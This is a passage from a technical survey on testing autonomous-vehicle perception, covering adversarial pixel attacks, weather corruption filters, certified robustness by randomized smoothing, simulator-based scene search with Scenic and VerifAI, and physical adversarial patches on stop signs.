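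They tested this and five other attacks on three datasets, including the central part of Cityscapes images, with 300 steps per attack. The table gives the share of Cityscapes pixels that two versions of PSPNet, a widely used network, still labelled correctly. One version was trained normally, and the other was trained adversarially, which means it also learned from attacked images. "Strongest" is the best result of any of the six attacks.

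| Limit per value | Ordinary training, average loss | Ordinary training, strongest | Adversarial training, average loss | Adversarial training, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.3% | 95.3% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 0.25/255 | 22.1% | 6.5% | 72.0% | 62.9% |
| 0.5/255 | 5.3% | 0.2% | 42.2% | 26.2% |
| 1/255 | 3.9% | 0.0% | 16.2% | 2.7% |

If a model is trained in the ordinary way, changing each pixel value by one brightness step (1/255) is enough to ruin its whole interpretation of the image. Adversarial training helps against smaller changes but hardly at all against changes of this size. By comparison, when Woodlief and colleagues pasted in or recoloured objects, accuracy rarely fell by as much as one point.

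Goodfellow and colleagues point out that digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255. The two smallest limits in the table are below that threshold. A change of 0.25/255, for example, would disappear when the attacked image was saved in that format. The 62.9% and 6.5% in the table therefore come from inputs that an 8-bit camera could not deliver. The results at 1/255 do not have this problem.

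A network that withstands one attack may still fail under another, so a good score has to be read together with the attack used. Tested only with the attack on average loss, the adversarially trained network would have scored 16.2% at 1/255, six times its accuracy under the strongest attack. According to Matyasko and colleagues, weak attacks once led researchers to believe that segmentation networks, which label every pixel, were inherently more robust than classifiers. Mądry and colleagues' restarts are also limited as evidence for street images. They may find nearly the highest loss, but in segmentation, maximizing the average loss is a different goal from maximizing the number of wrong pixels.

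*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) applies such attacks on a much larger scale, to 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. When each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, almost all of the segmentation models failed completely, so they could not be ranked. They did somewhat better when the limit applied to the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, but the supplement gives ε = 8/255 for that limit too. On an ordinary photograph, a total distance of 8/255, or about 0.03, is hundreds of times smaller than what the per-value limit allows, so the better scores may reflect the weaker attack more than the models' robustness.

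### Noise, blur and weather filters

Most trouble with a camera comes from rain, dirt, darkness and movement, none of which follows a gradient. A standard set of filters known as the Common Corruptions imitates such problems at five levels of severity. Its 15 filters are:

- three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise),
- four kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom),
- snow, frost, fog and brightness,
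- contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The original image's labels still apply after most of these changes. Elastic distortion is an exception because it moves pixels, so the outlines in the labels no longer fit exactly.

DeepXplore (2017) and DeepTest (2018) are early tools for testing driving networks. DeepXplore gives one image to several networks trained for the same task and follows the gradient to change the image until one network disagrees with the rest. This needs no labels but misses mistakes that all the networks share. The tool allows only changes such as different lighting or small black rectangles. DeepTest applies transformations such as rotation, blur, fog and rain to the input images of steering networks, and reports an error if the steering angle changes too much. That rule is questionable for some transformations. For example, shifting the whole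 image sideways makes the car appear to be elsewhere in its lane, where a different steering angle may be correct. Both tools also favour images that activate new parts of the network, a criterion called neuron coverage.

Woodlief and colleagues consider added fog more likely to be conforming than rectangles that cover parts of the picture. A rectangle can also partly hide several people, which makes the correct interpretation unclear. They expect simple filters to require the fewest resources for making new tests, but the tests stay close to the original recordings.

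A uniform grey filter imitates fog poorly because it ignores distance. In real fog, light from an object fades with distance, and grey light scattered by the droplets replaces it. The share that gets through is e^(−βd), where d is the distance and β describes the density of the fog. With β = 0.02 per metre, a van 12 metres away keeps about 79% of its contrast, while a car 100 metres away keeps about 14%. A uniform grey layer over the photograph fades both equally, so it makes the van too hard to see or the car too easy to see.

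*RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a benchmark for driving systems based on vision-language models, adds fog to camera images with a ready-made filter, using grey masks of 10%, 30% and 50% for its three levels of difficulty. It simulates fog separately for lidar, with settings of 0.005, 0.02 and 0.06. If those settings are values of β, they correspond to visual ranges of roughly 600, 150 and 50 metres. The procedure does not ensure that the camera and lidar fog are equally dense at each level, so a system that combines the two sensors may be tested in weather that could not occur.

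*FogDrive* (2026) avoids this by starting in the CARLA simulator, where the distance of every surface is known. It contains about 660 scenes with 133,000 frames, each in clear weather and in three densities of fog. Physical models degrade the camera and lidar data without changing the arrangement of the scene. Detectors trained directly on foggy data did better than those given images from which another program had removed the fog. PSNR and SSIM, two standard measures of how closely a cleaned image matches the clear original, did not predict how well the detector worked. Since PSNR is a rescaled form of the Euclidean distance, this confirms in practice that pixel distance is a poor guide to what matters for perception. However, using a simulator to get known distances introduces the simulation-to-reality gap.

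*DRIVE-C* (2026) instead applies controlled degradations to real driving footage, including glare, low light, compression and partial covering of the view. Another problem with all such collections is that developers can train on the same filters that the test uses. *RESBev* (2026), a method for making perception more robust, guards against this in its test protocol. The network trains with five disturbances, including fog, lost frames and both gradient methods described above. The test adds five that were not used in training, including snow, darkness and a failed camera.

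### Synthetic and real bad weather

A filter need not look convincing if the networks that do badly on filtered images also do badly in real weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is true of segmentation networks. They measured the accuracy of networks trained on Cityscapes on two sets of images: Cityscapes images altered by the 15 filters at the middle level of severity, and ACDC, a dataset of real streets in fog, rain, snow and at night. They then calculated how the two sets of scores correlated across the networks, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

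| Filter | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the filters as a whole are a reliable stand-in for real conditions, though individual filters may not be. The weak result for night is unsurprising because the standard brightness filter makes images brighter. More surprisingly, the frost filter, which lays a picture of ice over the photograph, predicts performance in real fog much better than the fog filter does. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog may change the image in moderately similar ways. Another explanation is that some networks are better at everything, so almost any moderately difficult filter would rank them in a similar order. If so, the high value for snow would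 be weaker evidence that the snow filter captures anything specific to snow.

Even a perfect correlation would not show how badly a network performs in real weather. If a filter lowers every network's score by 5 points and real fog lowers it by 40, the two rankings are identical, but an engineer who relied on the filter would greatly underestimate the danger. The correlations support using filters to choose between networks, but not to decide whether a network is safe in fog.

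### What can be proved

Attacks and filters can only find failures, so researchers have looked for certificates, which are proofs that no change up to a certain size alters the answer. Exact proofs take far too much computation for large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids this problem by building a smoothed classifier from the original network. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, uses the original network to classify each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer.

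Let p be the probability that the network gives the top class on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the smoothed answer cannot change as long as the Euclidean distance of δ is below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof runs roughly like this:

1. Adding δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The shifted cloud still overlaps with the old one.
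2. Of all classifiers that assign a share p of the old cloud to the top class, the one that loses most from the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
3. For that classifier, the boundary lies at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the old cloud.
4. The top class therefore keeps more than half of the shifted cloud until the shift reaches this distance. Any other classifier does at least as well.

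The proof assumes nothing about how the network works, so it applies to networks of any size. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified distance R is about 1.16. A change of that size is enough to turn one colour value of a single pixel from black to full brightness. If the change is spread evenly over a 2048 by 1024 image, each value can change by only about an eighth of one brightness step. The faint noise, with a distance of 79, is nearly 70 times the certified distance.

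Methods that certify larger radii would not solve this problem for full-size street images. Adding the pedestrian changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 61, so a certificate large enough to cover the faint noise would also guarantee that the system gives the same answer when somebody appears on the road. Useful progress has to come from a different description of which changes are harmless.

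Calculating p exactly is impossible for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies and accept a 0.1% risk that the certificate is wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, this took 110 seconds per image. They could certify a correct answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate even on unaltered images. The versions used for these three radii classified 67%, 57% and 44% of unaltered images correctly.

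The method tolerates more noise at higher resolution, because a large picture of a dog is still recognisable under noise that would hide a small one. If the noise tolerated in street images grew in proportion to their size, σ could rise from 0.5 to about 3.2 and the radius to 7.5. The larger radius wouldn't help with a distant pedestrian 50 pixels tall, who would vanish in the stronger noise.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so the vehicle would have to run that version. A prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies per image, and the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close.

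### Brightness, rotation and camera motion

Gaussian smoothing yields certificates only for Euclidean distance. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes, as well as negative results about what smoothing can achieve. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues suggests a way to certify changes described by a single number, such as a change in brightness.

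The program adds one random number b to every value, instead of separate noise to each. The network's answer is then a function of b alone, and the theorem applies to any function. If σ is 0.1 and the network gives the same class in 99% of cases, the smoothed answer holds for every shift in brightness up to 0.23. On a full-size street image, a shift of 0.23 has a Euclidean distance of about 580, roughly 500 times the earlier radius. The certified distance is this large because the certificate covers only uniform changes in brightness, which do not include adding a pedestrian to the image.

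The argument requires that two successive changes combine into one change of the same kind. Brightness changes do this until pixel values reach 0 or 1. Rotations do it only roughly, because each rotation of a digital image estimates new pixel values from their neighbours and loses the corners. A certificate for rotation has to allow for these errors. Camera motion is harder because a sideways move reveals surfaces that were hidden before, such as those behind a parked van, and these can't be calculated from the old photograph. The program needs a 3D model of the street, so the certificate depends on that model's accuracy.

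The experiments of Cohen and colleagues cover only classification, but perception software must produce much more than one class per image. For segmentation, a program could hold a separate vote at each pixel. With a 0.1% risk per pixel, up to 2,100 of the two million pixels in a street image could carry a wrong certificate. Lowering the risk per pixel until the risk for the whole image is 0.1% only reduces the largest radius that 100,000 copies can support from about 3.8σ to 3.5σ. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. If it grows in proportion to the number of pixels, it would rise from 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture to well over an hour for a Cityscapes image. A simple vote is impossible for an object detector, because it returns boxes with coordinates, but a tester could certify its answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a pedestrian in a given part of the image.

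### Cheap failures and unlikely noise

Gradient-based tests need only one annotated image and some computing time, and the label is usually reliable because nothing in the scene has moved. The altered images can also be used for training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a small network on one-step attacks against handwritten digits, and its error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They concede that these inputs are unlikely to occur naturally, but argue that the inputs expose flaws in how the network distinguishes between classes. A network that misses an entire street when each value in the image changes by at most one brightness step has not learned what a road is in the way a person has.

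The objection is that a camera will almost never produce the harmful pattern by chance. For a linear model with weights of equal size, the aligned change moves the output by εmn, as above. If every value instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is εm√n. For a full-size street image, √n is about 2,500, so random noise typically has about 1/2,500 of the aligned effect. In practice, it never reaches even a hundredth. Real networks are not linear, but experiments support the same conclusion. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network on random noise, it still misclassified between 86% and 90% of the attacked digits.

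*SemSegBench & DetecBench* offers little evidence that robustness against attacks goes along with robustness against bad weather, so the objection still matters, and engineers still have to test for conditions such as fog directly. For segmentation, the link between the two was positive but not strong, and it appeared only with the Euclidean limit. Object detectors showed no link, although most of their scores under corruption were too low to allow a firm conclusion.

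For most corner cases on the road, then, the objection seems right: a failure rate under attack is not an estimate of how often the system will fail in traffic. The tests are more relevant to security, where an attacker chooses the worst case. The attacker may not need the vehicle's exact network, because the same altered image often fools networks with a different design or different training data. But they do need a way to alter individual pixel values between the camera and the network. Without that access, they have to change something on the street, for example by putting up a printed patch.

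## Searching over scene parameters and physical objects

Testers can also change the scene itself in a simulator. They describe it with scene parameters, such as a pedestrian's position, and use a program to search for values at which the perception software fails. The simulator renders every image from a 3D model, so the search cannot use the fine noise patterns of a pixel attack. The simulator also supplies the labels, as it does for other simulated scenes.

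### One round of the search

Let z be the list of scene parameters and Z the set of values that the tester allows. The simulator turns z into a sensor input s(z) and its interpretation i(z). If P is the system under test, the task is to find

z* = argmax f(z) over all z in Z, where f(z) = D(P(s(z)), i(z))

The failure score D measures how far the system's output is from the expected interpretation. Testers rarely need to find the highest score, because any scene that scores above a chosen threshold is a counterexample, meaning a scene in which the system fails.

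Take the earlier street with a pedestrian behind a parked van. Let z contain the height of the sun, the distance by which the pedestrian sticks out from behind the van, and the brightness of the pedestrian's coat. D could be 1 minus the overlap between the box that the system draws around the pedestrian and the correct box, with anything above 0.5 counting as a failure. With invented numbers, one round goes like this:

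1. The search program proposes a sun height of 12°, a distance of 0.4 metres and a coat brightness of 0.2.
2. It checks that the proposal lies in Z. For example, the pedestrian must not stand inside the van.
3. The simulator renders the image and calculates the correct box.
4. The system under test returns a box that overlaps the correct one by 62%. The score is 0.38, so the system passes.
5. The program stores the score and chooses the next proposal. If darker coats have scored higher so far, it may try a brightness of 0.1.

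Trying every combination soon becomes impossible. With eight parameters and ten values for each, there are 100 million scenes, which would take over three years at one scene per second. Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the next proposal:

- Random search ignores the scores. It is easy to run on many computers at once and is the standard against which to judge the other methods.
- Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the score of untested scenes and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries a scene that looks promising or uncertain, which suits slow simulators.
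- Evolutionary search keeps the highest-scoring scenes, combines their values and adds small random changes.
- Gradient-based search calculates how the score changes with each parameter, as a pixel attack does for each pixel. This requires a renderer whose output the program can differentiate.
- Reinforcement learning suits tests that unfold over time, because it learns which sequence of changes leads to a failure.

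*A LiDAR Point Cloud Generator* (2018), an early example of plain sampling, produces lidar data from video game scenes. In one demonstration, it varies only the position of a single car.

### Scenes as short programs

Most lists of numbers do not describe a sensible street. As Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scenic*, a dozen cars placed completely at random would face sideways or overlap. Their language, the same Scenic in which language models have written scenes, lets a designer say which objects a scene contains, how they relate to each other, and which values may vary. This program is a shortened version of one of theirs, with a distance limit added:

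```
ego = Car
front = Car visible
side = Uniform(1, -1) * (1.25, 2.75)
Car beyond front by side @ (4, 10)
require (distance to front) < 30
```

The first line puts the car with the camera at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic. The second adds another car within its view. The third picks left or right with equal probability and a distance between 1.25 and 2.75 metres. The fourth places a third car 4 to 10 metres behind the second, as seen from the camera, and shifts it sideways by that distance so that part of it sticks out from behind the second car. The last line sets a hard requirement that every scene must meet.

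Scenic also has built-in hard requirements that objects must not overlap, must lie within the map and must be in view of the camera. "In view" only means within a certain range and angle, so a car completely hidden by another still counts. The sideways shift in the program is therefore essential. A designer can also write soft requirements, such as `require[0.9]` for a condition that should hold in at least 90% of scenes. The command `mutate` adds random noise to the position and heading of objects, which is useful for varying a recorded scene.

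To generate a scene, Scenic draws all the random values and checks the requirements. If one fails, it discards the whole scene and starts again. This procedure, called rejection sampling, preserves the probabilities that the designer specified, but it never ends if the requirements cannot be met. For all the reasonable programs they tried, Fremont and colleagues needed at most several hundred attempts per scene, which took a few seconds. First excluding parts of the road where the objects cannot fit could reduce the number of attempts by a factor of three or more.

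### Car detection in a video game

Fremont and colleagues used the game Grand Theft Auto V as their renderer and tested squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars. They trained it on 4,000 images of one to four cars, then wrote separate programs for sunny noons and rainy midnights. Precision was 85.7% at noon and 72.8% at midnight, while recall hardly differed (94.3% and 92.8%). On rainy nights, the network drew more false or badly placed boxes but missed few additional cars.

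They then looked at cars that partly hide each other. They trained the network on 5,000 images from an existing dataset, which other researchers had made by letting the game's own drivers roam around. In a second version they replaced 250 of these images with images of overlapping cars from Scenic. The table gives averages over eight training runs:

| Training images | Precision, ordinary scenes | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars |
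|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset only | 72.9% | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| 5% replaced | 73.1% | 68.9% | 67.3% |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by 6.1 points with no loss on ordinary scenes. But results varied between runs by ±6.1 points for the existing dataset and ±3.2 for the mixture, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

In the most instructive experiment, Fremont and colleagues started from an image in which the network had mistaken one car, seen from behind at a slight angle, for three. They wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, and generated 150 images from each. Precision was still only 50.5% with a different background, but it was 62.8% with small changes in the car's position and angle, and 80.3% with other car models and colours. Further variations showed that the car's closeness to the camera and the viewing angle also contributed to the failure,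 and that the car's model mattered little for close cars.

Replacing a tenth of the training images with scenes of close cars raised precision on the general test set from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell slightly from 92.7% to 91.6%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the image the model had originally failed on instead lowered precision to 78.7%. Knowing why the model failed on that image was therefore more useful than the image itself. All the test images came from the same game, so these gains may not carry over to photographs.

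### Searching for a counterexample

Scenic samples scenes without regard to how the system under test performs on them. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit that connects Scenic to a search. The toolkit takes a list of parameters or a Scenic program, sends each proposed scene to a simulator, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next scene. Its methods include random sampling, Bayesian optimisation and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the sampling probabilities towards the parameter values on which the system performed worst. VerifAI stores every counterexample in a table with one column per parameter, so an engineer can see what the failures have in common.

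VerifAI usually scores the behaviour of the whole vehicle, because Dreossi and colleagues consider it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to specify what a perception network should do. If the rule is that the car must stay at least 1 metre from a row of traffic cones, the score is the smallest value of (distance − 1) during the drive. A car that comes within 1.4 metres scores 0.4, and one that comes within 0.7 metres scores −0.3 and has broken the rule. The search tries to find the lowest score, using near misses to choose where to look next.

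In Dreossi and colleagues' main example, a broken-down car and some cones block the road. A version of squeezeDet estimates the distance to the cones, and the test car changes lane when the estimate falls below 15 metres. The search could vary the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the test car. It found that the network fails to detect the cones when the car behind them is orange, so the test car changes lane too late and crashes. The search found this scene automatically, though a person could have thought of it. They do not report how often their guided search found such failures compared with random sampling.

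*Scenic* (2020) extended the earlier tool to scenes that change over time. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) used VerifAI to find failures in TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft on the ground by camera, and then used those failures to retrain its network.

Scenic and VerifAI lie between the symbolic and numerical methods. Like an ontology, a Scenic program names classes of objects, relates them and rules out combinations. The answer set solver in the scene generator of Bozzato and colleagues can add or remove a class of object but handles fine-grained distances poorly. By contrast, a search over a Scenic program can move a car by a centimetre, but it can replace the car with a rolling container only if the designer has listed that option. An obvious way to combine the two approaches would be to let a logic solver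 choose the objects and relations, then write each result as a Scenic program and search over the remaining numbers.

### The most likely failure in the rain

A search for the highest failure score tends to end in extreme conditions. If rain is one of the parameters, the worst scene may be a downpour too heavy to occur in reality. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to lidar perception in simulated rain.

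Their system under test has three parts in a row. A detector finds vehicles in each lidar scan, a tracker links the detections over time, and a predictor estimates where each vehicle will go. A small detection error can grow on its way through the system, so Delecki and colleagues disturb whole sequences of scans:

1. The search program chooses a random seed, a number that determines where the simulated raindrops are. The same seed always gives the same rain, so the program can repeat a promising sequence.
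2. A physical model of rain removes some lidar points, shifts others and adds false echoes from drops.
3. The perception system processes the disturbed scan and updates its tracks and predictions.
4. If the system has now failed, the sequence ends with a reward of 0. Otherwise the program receives log p(a), where p(a) is the probability of the disturbance, and continues with the next scan.
5. If the recording ends without a failure, the program receives a large penalty.

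The logarithm of a probability is negative, so unlikely rain lowers the total reward more than likely rain does. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sequence with the highest total reward is the most probable one that leads to a failure. The program looks for this sequence with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries branching sequences of choices and spends more time on the branches that have produced high rewards.

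A small experiment shows the benefit of planning over time. The only disturbance was the removal of points from one turning car. Each point had a 10% chance of being removed, so each additional missing point made a disturbance nine times less likely. The search found that removing 15 points from the front of the car in a single scan was enough to make the detector estimate that the car was facing almost backwards, and the predictor then forecast that it would move in the wrong direction. ISO, an attack that removes the points most important to the detector, removed 112 points over the whole sequence.

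Delecki and colleagues then ran up to 2,000 search rounds on each of 123 clear-weather recordings from nuScenes. They counted a tracking failure when the system lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres, and a prediction failure when all five of the predictor's top paths ended more than 15 metres from where the vehicle went. They excluded failures that also occurred without rain. In the table, "heavy" means 20 to 40 millimetres of rain per hour and "milder" means 5 to 15.

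| Method | Recordings with a failure | Average observations up to the failure |
|---|---|---|
| ISO attack | 69.1% | 5.8 |
| Random search, heavy rain | 25.1% | 12.2 |
| Adaptive stress testing, heavy rain | 51.2% | 7.5 |
| Random search, milder rain | 22.1% | 13.9 |
| Adaptive stress testing, milder rain | 31.7% | 8.6 |

The guided search clearly beats random search in heavy rain and is moderately better in milder rain. Its failures come sooner partly because every further scan adds a negative number to the reward. The ISO attack has the highest failure rate, but it removes 8.1% of the points on the affected vehicle, and rain is unlikely to remove points so selectively. The stress test removed only about 0.04%, so a car that returns a few hundred points would lose less than one on average. Most of the test's failures therefore presumably came from shifted points and false echoes rather than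 missing points.

All the failures in the table are tracking failures. When only prediction failures counted, the stress test found them in 29.3% of recordings, random search in 21.9% and the ISO attack in none. In one prediction failure, a car in the next lane drives straight on from a traffic light, but the rain makes it appear to turn into the test vehicle's path. The test vehicle might then brake hard unnecessarily.

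"Most likely" means most likely according to the rain model, which covers drops in the air but not, for example, spray from truck tyres. The stress test also finds only one path to failure for each recording and does not estimate how often the system fails in rain. It took about 90 minutes per recording on a desktop computer, compared with 60 for random search and 200 for the ISO attack.

### Dangerous manoeuvres from a formula

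A designer can also use scene parameters without any search. DANGER, which Xu (2023) describes in *A Framework for Generating Dangerous Scenes*, moves one vehicle in a recorded drive along a new path. Five formulas define the possible manoeuvres: leaving a row of parked cars, cutting in, cutting in from the opposite lane, weaving from side to side, and braking. For the cut-in, the sideways position y after x metres is

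y = yₑ · (x/xₑ − sin(2πx/xₑ) / 2π)

where xₑ is the length of the manoeuvre and yₑ its width. With xₑ = 10 and yₑ = 5, the vehicle has moved sideways by about 0.45 metres after a quarter of the distance and 2.5 metres after half. It starts gently, as a real car would. A slalom follows a sine wave, and braking replaces the recorded speed with one that falls at a constant rate, apart from a short transition at each end.

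The program calculates the vehicle's new position and heading in each frame and passes them to a neural network called 3D-SDN. This network separates an image into the layout of the scene, the shapes and positions of the vehicles, and their surface appearance, then redraws the image with the chosen vehicle moved. The recordings come from Virtual KITTI, which contains computer-generated copies of five real drives from the KITTI dataset. *A Framework for Generating Dangerous Scenes for Testing Robustness*, the earlier workshop paper, also used Virtual KITTI's successor, Virtual KITTI 2. Xu used 18 sets of parameters for each drive to produce 90 new sequences with 4,527 images in total.

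Xu used a corner-case score to check whether the new sequences are more dangerous. One network predicts the next frame of the video, another finds the road users, and the score is high when the prediction is wrong about road users close to the camera. The average score was 2.27 times that of the original drive for the cut-in, 1.99 times for braking, 1.97 times for the cut-in from the opposite lane, 1.09 times for the slalom and 0.97 times for leaving a parking space.

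The video was therefore less predictable for three of the five manoeuvres, but the cause is unclear. A game engine produced the original frames, whereas a network redrew the edited ones. If the redrawn car flickers or changes shape between frames, the score rises even when the manoeuvre is harmless. Xu could have separated the two effects by redrawing the original drives without moving anything. On real photographs from the Waymo Open Dataset, the network did well on the images it was trained on but poorly on others from the same recordings.

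*CriticalScenes* (2026), an advanced example of this kind of editing, rebuilds real nuScenes recordings with Street Gaussians, as *CARLA-GS* does with Waymo's. It then chooses a vehicle and a conflict location, and searches for a configuration that puts the vehicle on a collision course with the recording car. It also constructs a path that lets the recording car avoid the crash. After rendering, it repairs the images and applies quality checks. The scenes are used to train planners, so *CriticalScenes*, like DANGER, provides difficult scenes but doesn't search for perception failures.

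### Objects that can stand on a real road

Some changes to a simulated scene can also be made in the real world, such as printing a pattern on a traffic sign or a T-shirt. These changes make useful tests because the correct interpretation is certain. A perception system should still recognize a stop sign with a sticker on it and a person wearing a strange T-shirt.

A physical change has to satisfy more conditions than a pixel perturbation. The pattern must be confined to a surface that somebody can reach and use colours that a printer can reproduce. The same pattern must also work in a large share of the images a car's camera takes as it approaches a sign, which vary in distance, angle and lighting. Researchers therefore optimise the average effect over many simulated views. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which studies patches along the edge of traffic signs, lists efficacy, repeatability,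 low cost and stealth as the main measures of such attacks. A tester does not need stealth and can use a conspicuous pattern, as long as it exposes a fault that ordinary graffiti or dirt might also trigger.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A detector that misses a stop sign in most images does not necessarily make the car drive past it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. They printed stop signs with patterns from earlier research, put them beside a real road and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They ran four object detectors on the videos to measure how often each one missed the sign at each distance. They then simulated a car approaching a stop sign with a complete driving system, including tracking, planning and control, and removed the sign from the detector's output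 at the measured rates.

The earlier patterns never made the simulated car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. The table compares three of them with versions that Wang and colleagues designed to account for the car's braking distance and tracker. "Images missed" is an average over all distances.

| Detector | Images missed, earlier pattern | Runs past the stop line | Images missed, new pattern | Runs past the stop line |
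|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 40% to 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 0% to 100% |

One reason for the zeros is the tracker. Baidu's Apollo driving software drops an object only after six misses in a row. A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, YOLO v3 still detected it in 90.4% of images with one of the patterns. At a miss rate of 9.6%, the probability of six misses in any given six images is less than one in a million.

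The 71.2% figure for YOLO v2 also exaggerates the pattern's effect. Beyond 20 metres, the detector missed the stop sign with or without the pattern. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the patterned sign slightly more often than the plain one. Averaged over the same distances, it would have missed the plain sign in about 66% of images, so the pattern accounts for only about 5 percentage points. To measure a physical attack's effect, its success rate has to be compared with the miss rate for the unaltered object.

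However, the zeros do not show that the car is safe in general. An earlier pattern made the car cross the line in up to half of the runs when the tracker dropped objects quickly and the car braked gently. The simulator also determined independently for each image whether the detector missed the sign. On a real road, successive images are almost identical, so misses probably come in clusters, which cause a tracker to drop an object. The experiment may therefore underestimate the danger.

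For pedestrians, by contrast, collisions occurred in about 47% of simulated runs with an existing T-shirt pattern digitally inserted into real footage, and in about 82% with a version adapted to the driving system. The comparison does not include a plain T-shirt, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the pattern caused.

Attacks on commercial systems show a similar gap between single successes and overall performance. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale measurement of such attacks on commercial sign recognition. Existing attacks succeeded every time against certain functions, but much less often overall than research on academic networks had suggested. A likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected. If one clear view is enough for detection, an attack that hides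 a sign has to work during the vehicle's whole approach. Storing detections could also make attacks that imitate a sign more effective, because they may need to succeed only once.

This supports scoring the whole vehicle, as VerifAI does, to judge whether a fault is dangerous. But a whole-vehicle test can miss perception faults. Though the car may stop in time after recognising a sign at the last moment, the same fault could cause a crash on a wet road. In a simulator, recording both the perception score and the whole-vehicle score for each run takes almost no extra work.

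### Asking for a given degree of rarity

Most of these searches, like many newer generators, push a scene towards failure without measuring how unusual the result is. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes several generators that steer a diffusion model towards dangerous behaviour, for example by rewarding collisions. In *How corner is a corner case?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead let the user request a scene of a given rarity.

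They measure danger by the time gap between two vehicles occupying the same piece of road, known as post-encroachment time. A gap of one second means different things in different traffic. In recordings of motorways with three to five vehicles in the scene, 31.9% of natural situations led to a gap of one second or less. With at least nine vehicles, 60.9% did. A user therefore requests a percentile p, and the program translates it into a gap for the traffic at hand:

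q(p) = F⁻¹(1 − p)

F gives the share of natural continuations of this traffic situation whose smallest gap is at or below a given value. At p = 0.9, the program targets a gap that only a tenth of those continuations would fall below. That gap may be a fraction of a second in crowded traffic and considerably longer in sparse traffic.

Each recorded situation has only one real continuation, so a network has to estimate F from many recordings. A diffusion model then generates the movements of all vehicles over the next seven seconds. During the last 15 of its 50 steps, the program measures the smallest gap and shifts the vehicles to bring that gap closer to the target. For 1,422 of 1,440 requests, the result was within 0.05 of the requested percentile. Without the shifting, this was true for only about a quarter of requests, although the model still received the request as an input. Existing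 generators met 13% to 16% of the requests.

The success rate depends on the estimate of F, which is used both to set the target and to judge the result. Liu and colleagues checked this estimate against more than 11,000 recorded clips. It was off by at most about 1 percentage point on the dangerous side, but by up to 8 on the harmless side, which is more than the tolerance of 5. These errors are averages over many situations, so the estimate for a single situation could be further off.

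The highest percentile they requested was 0.9, which one natural continuation in ten would exceed. That is far more common than anything most engineers would call a corner case. The network learned from 9,913 clips, which would contain hardly any examples of events that happen once in 100,000 situations.

The method also addresses traffic motion rather than perception. A distant pedestrian against a low sun may be invisible even though no vehicle comes near. Liu and colleagues note that the percentile could refer to another measure, given suitable data and a suitable generator. For perception, a tester might choose how much of a pedestrian is hidden, or how strongly the pedestrian stands out from the background, and request the rarest tenth of cases for a given kind of street. This would require recordings with reliable labels for the pedestrians who are hardest to see, and existing datasets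 are most likely to lack those labels.

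## What each method guarantees about realism

Liu and colleagues can request a traffic situation of a given rarity, but a scene of the right rarity may still look wrong to a camera or have the wrong labels. When people call a test scene realistic, they may have any of five questions in mind:

- Rules: is the scene consistent with the rules that somebody has written down? A pedestrian on two surfaces at once breaks a rule of the earlier street graph.
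- Physics: could real objects stand and move like this? A van cannot share its space with a lorry.
- Sensor: would a real camera or lidar record the scene like this? On a sunny day, a pasted car without a shadow fails.
- Labels: does the expected interpretation match what the sensor data show? If an image editor was supposed to add a pedestrian and didn't, the labels are wrong.
- Likelihood: does the scene occur often enough to matter, given the harm it could do?

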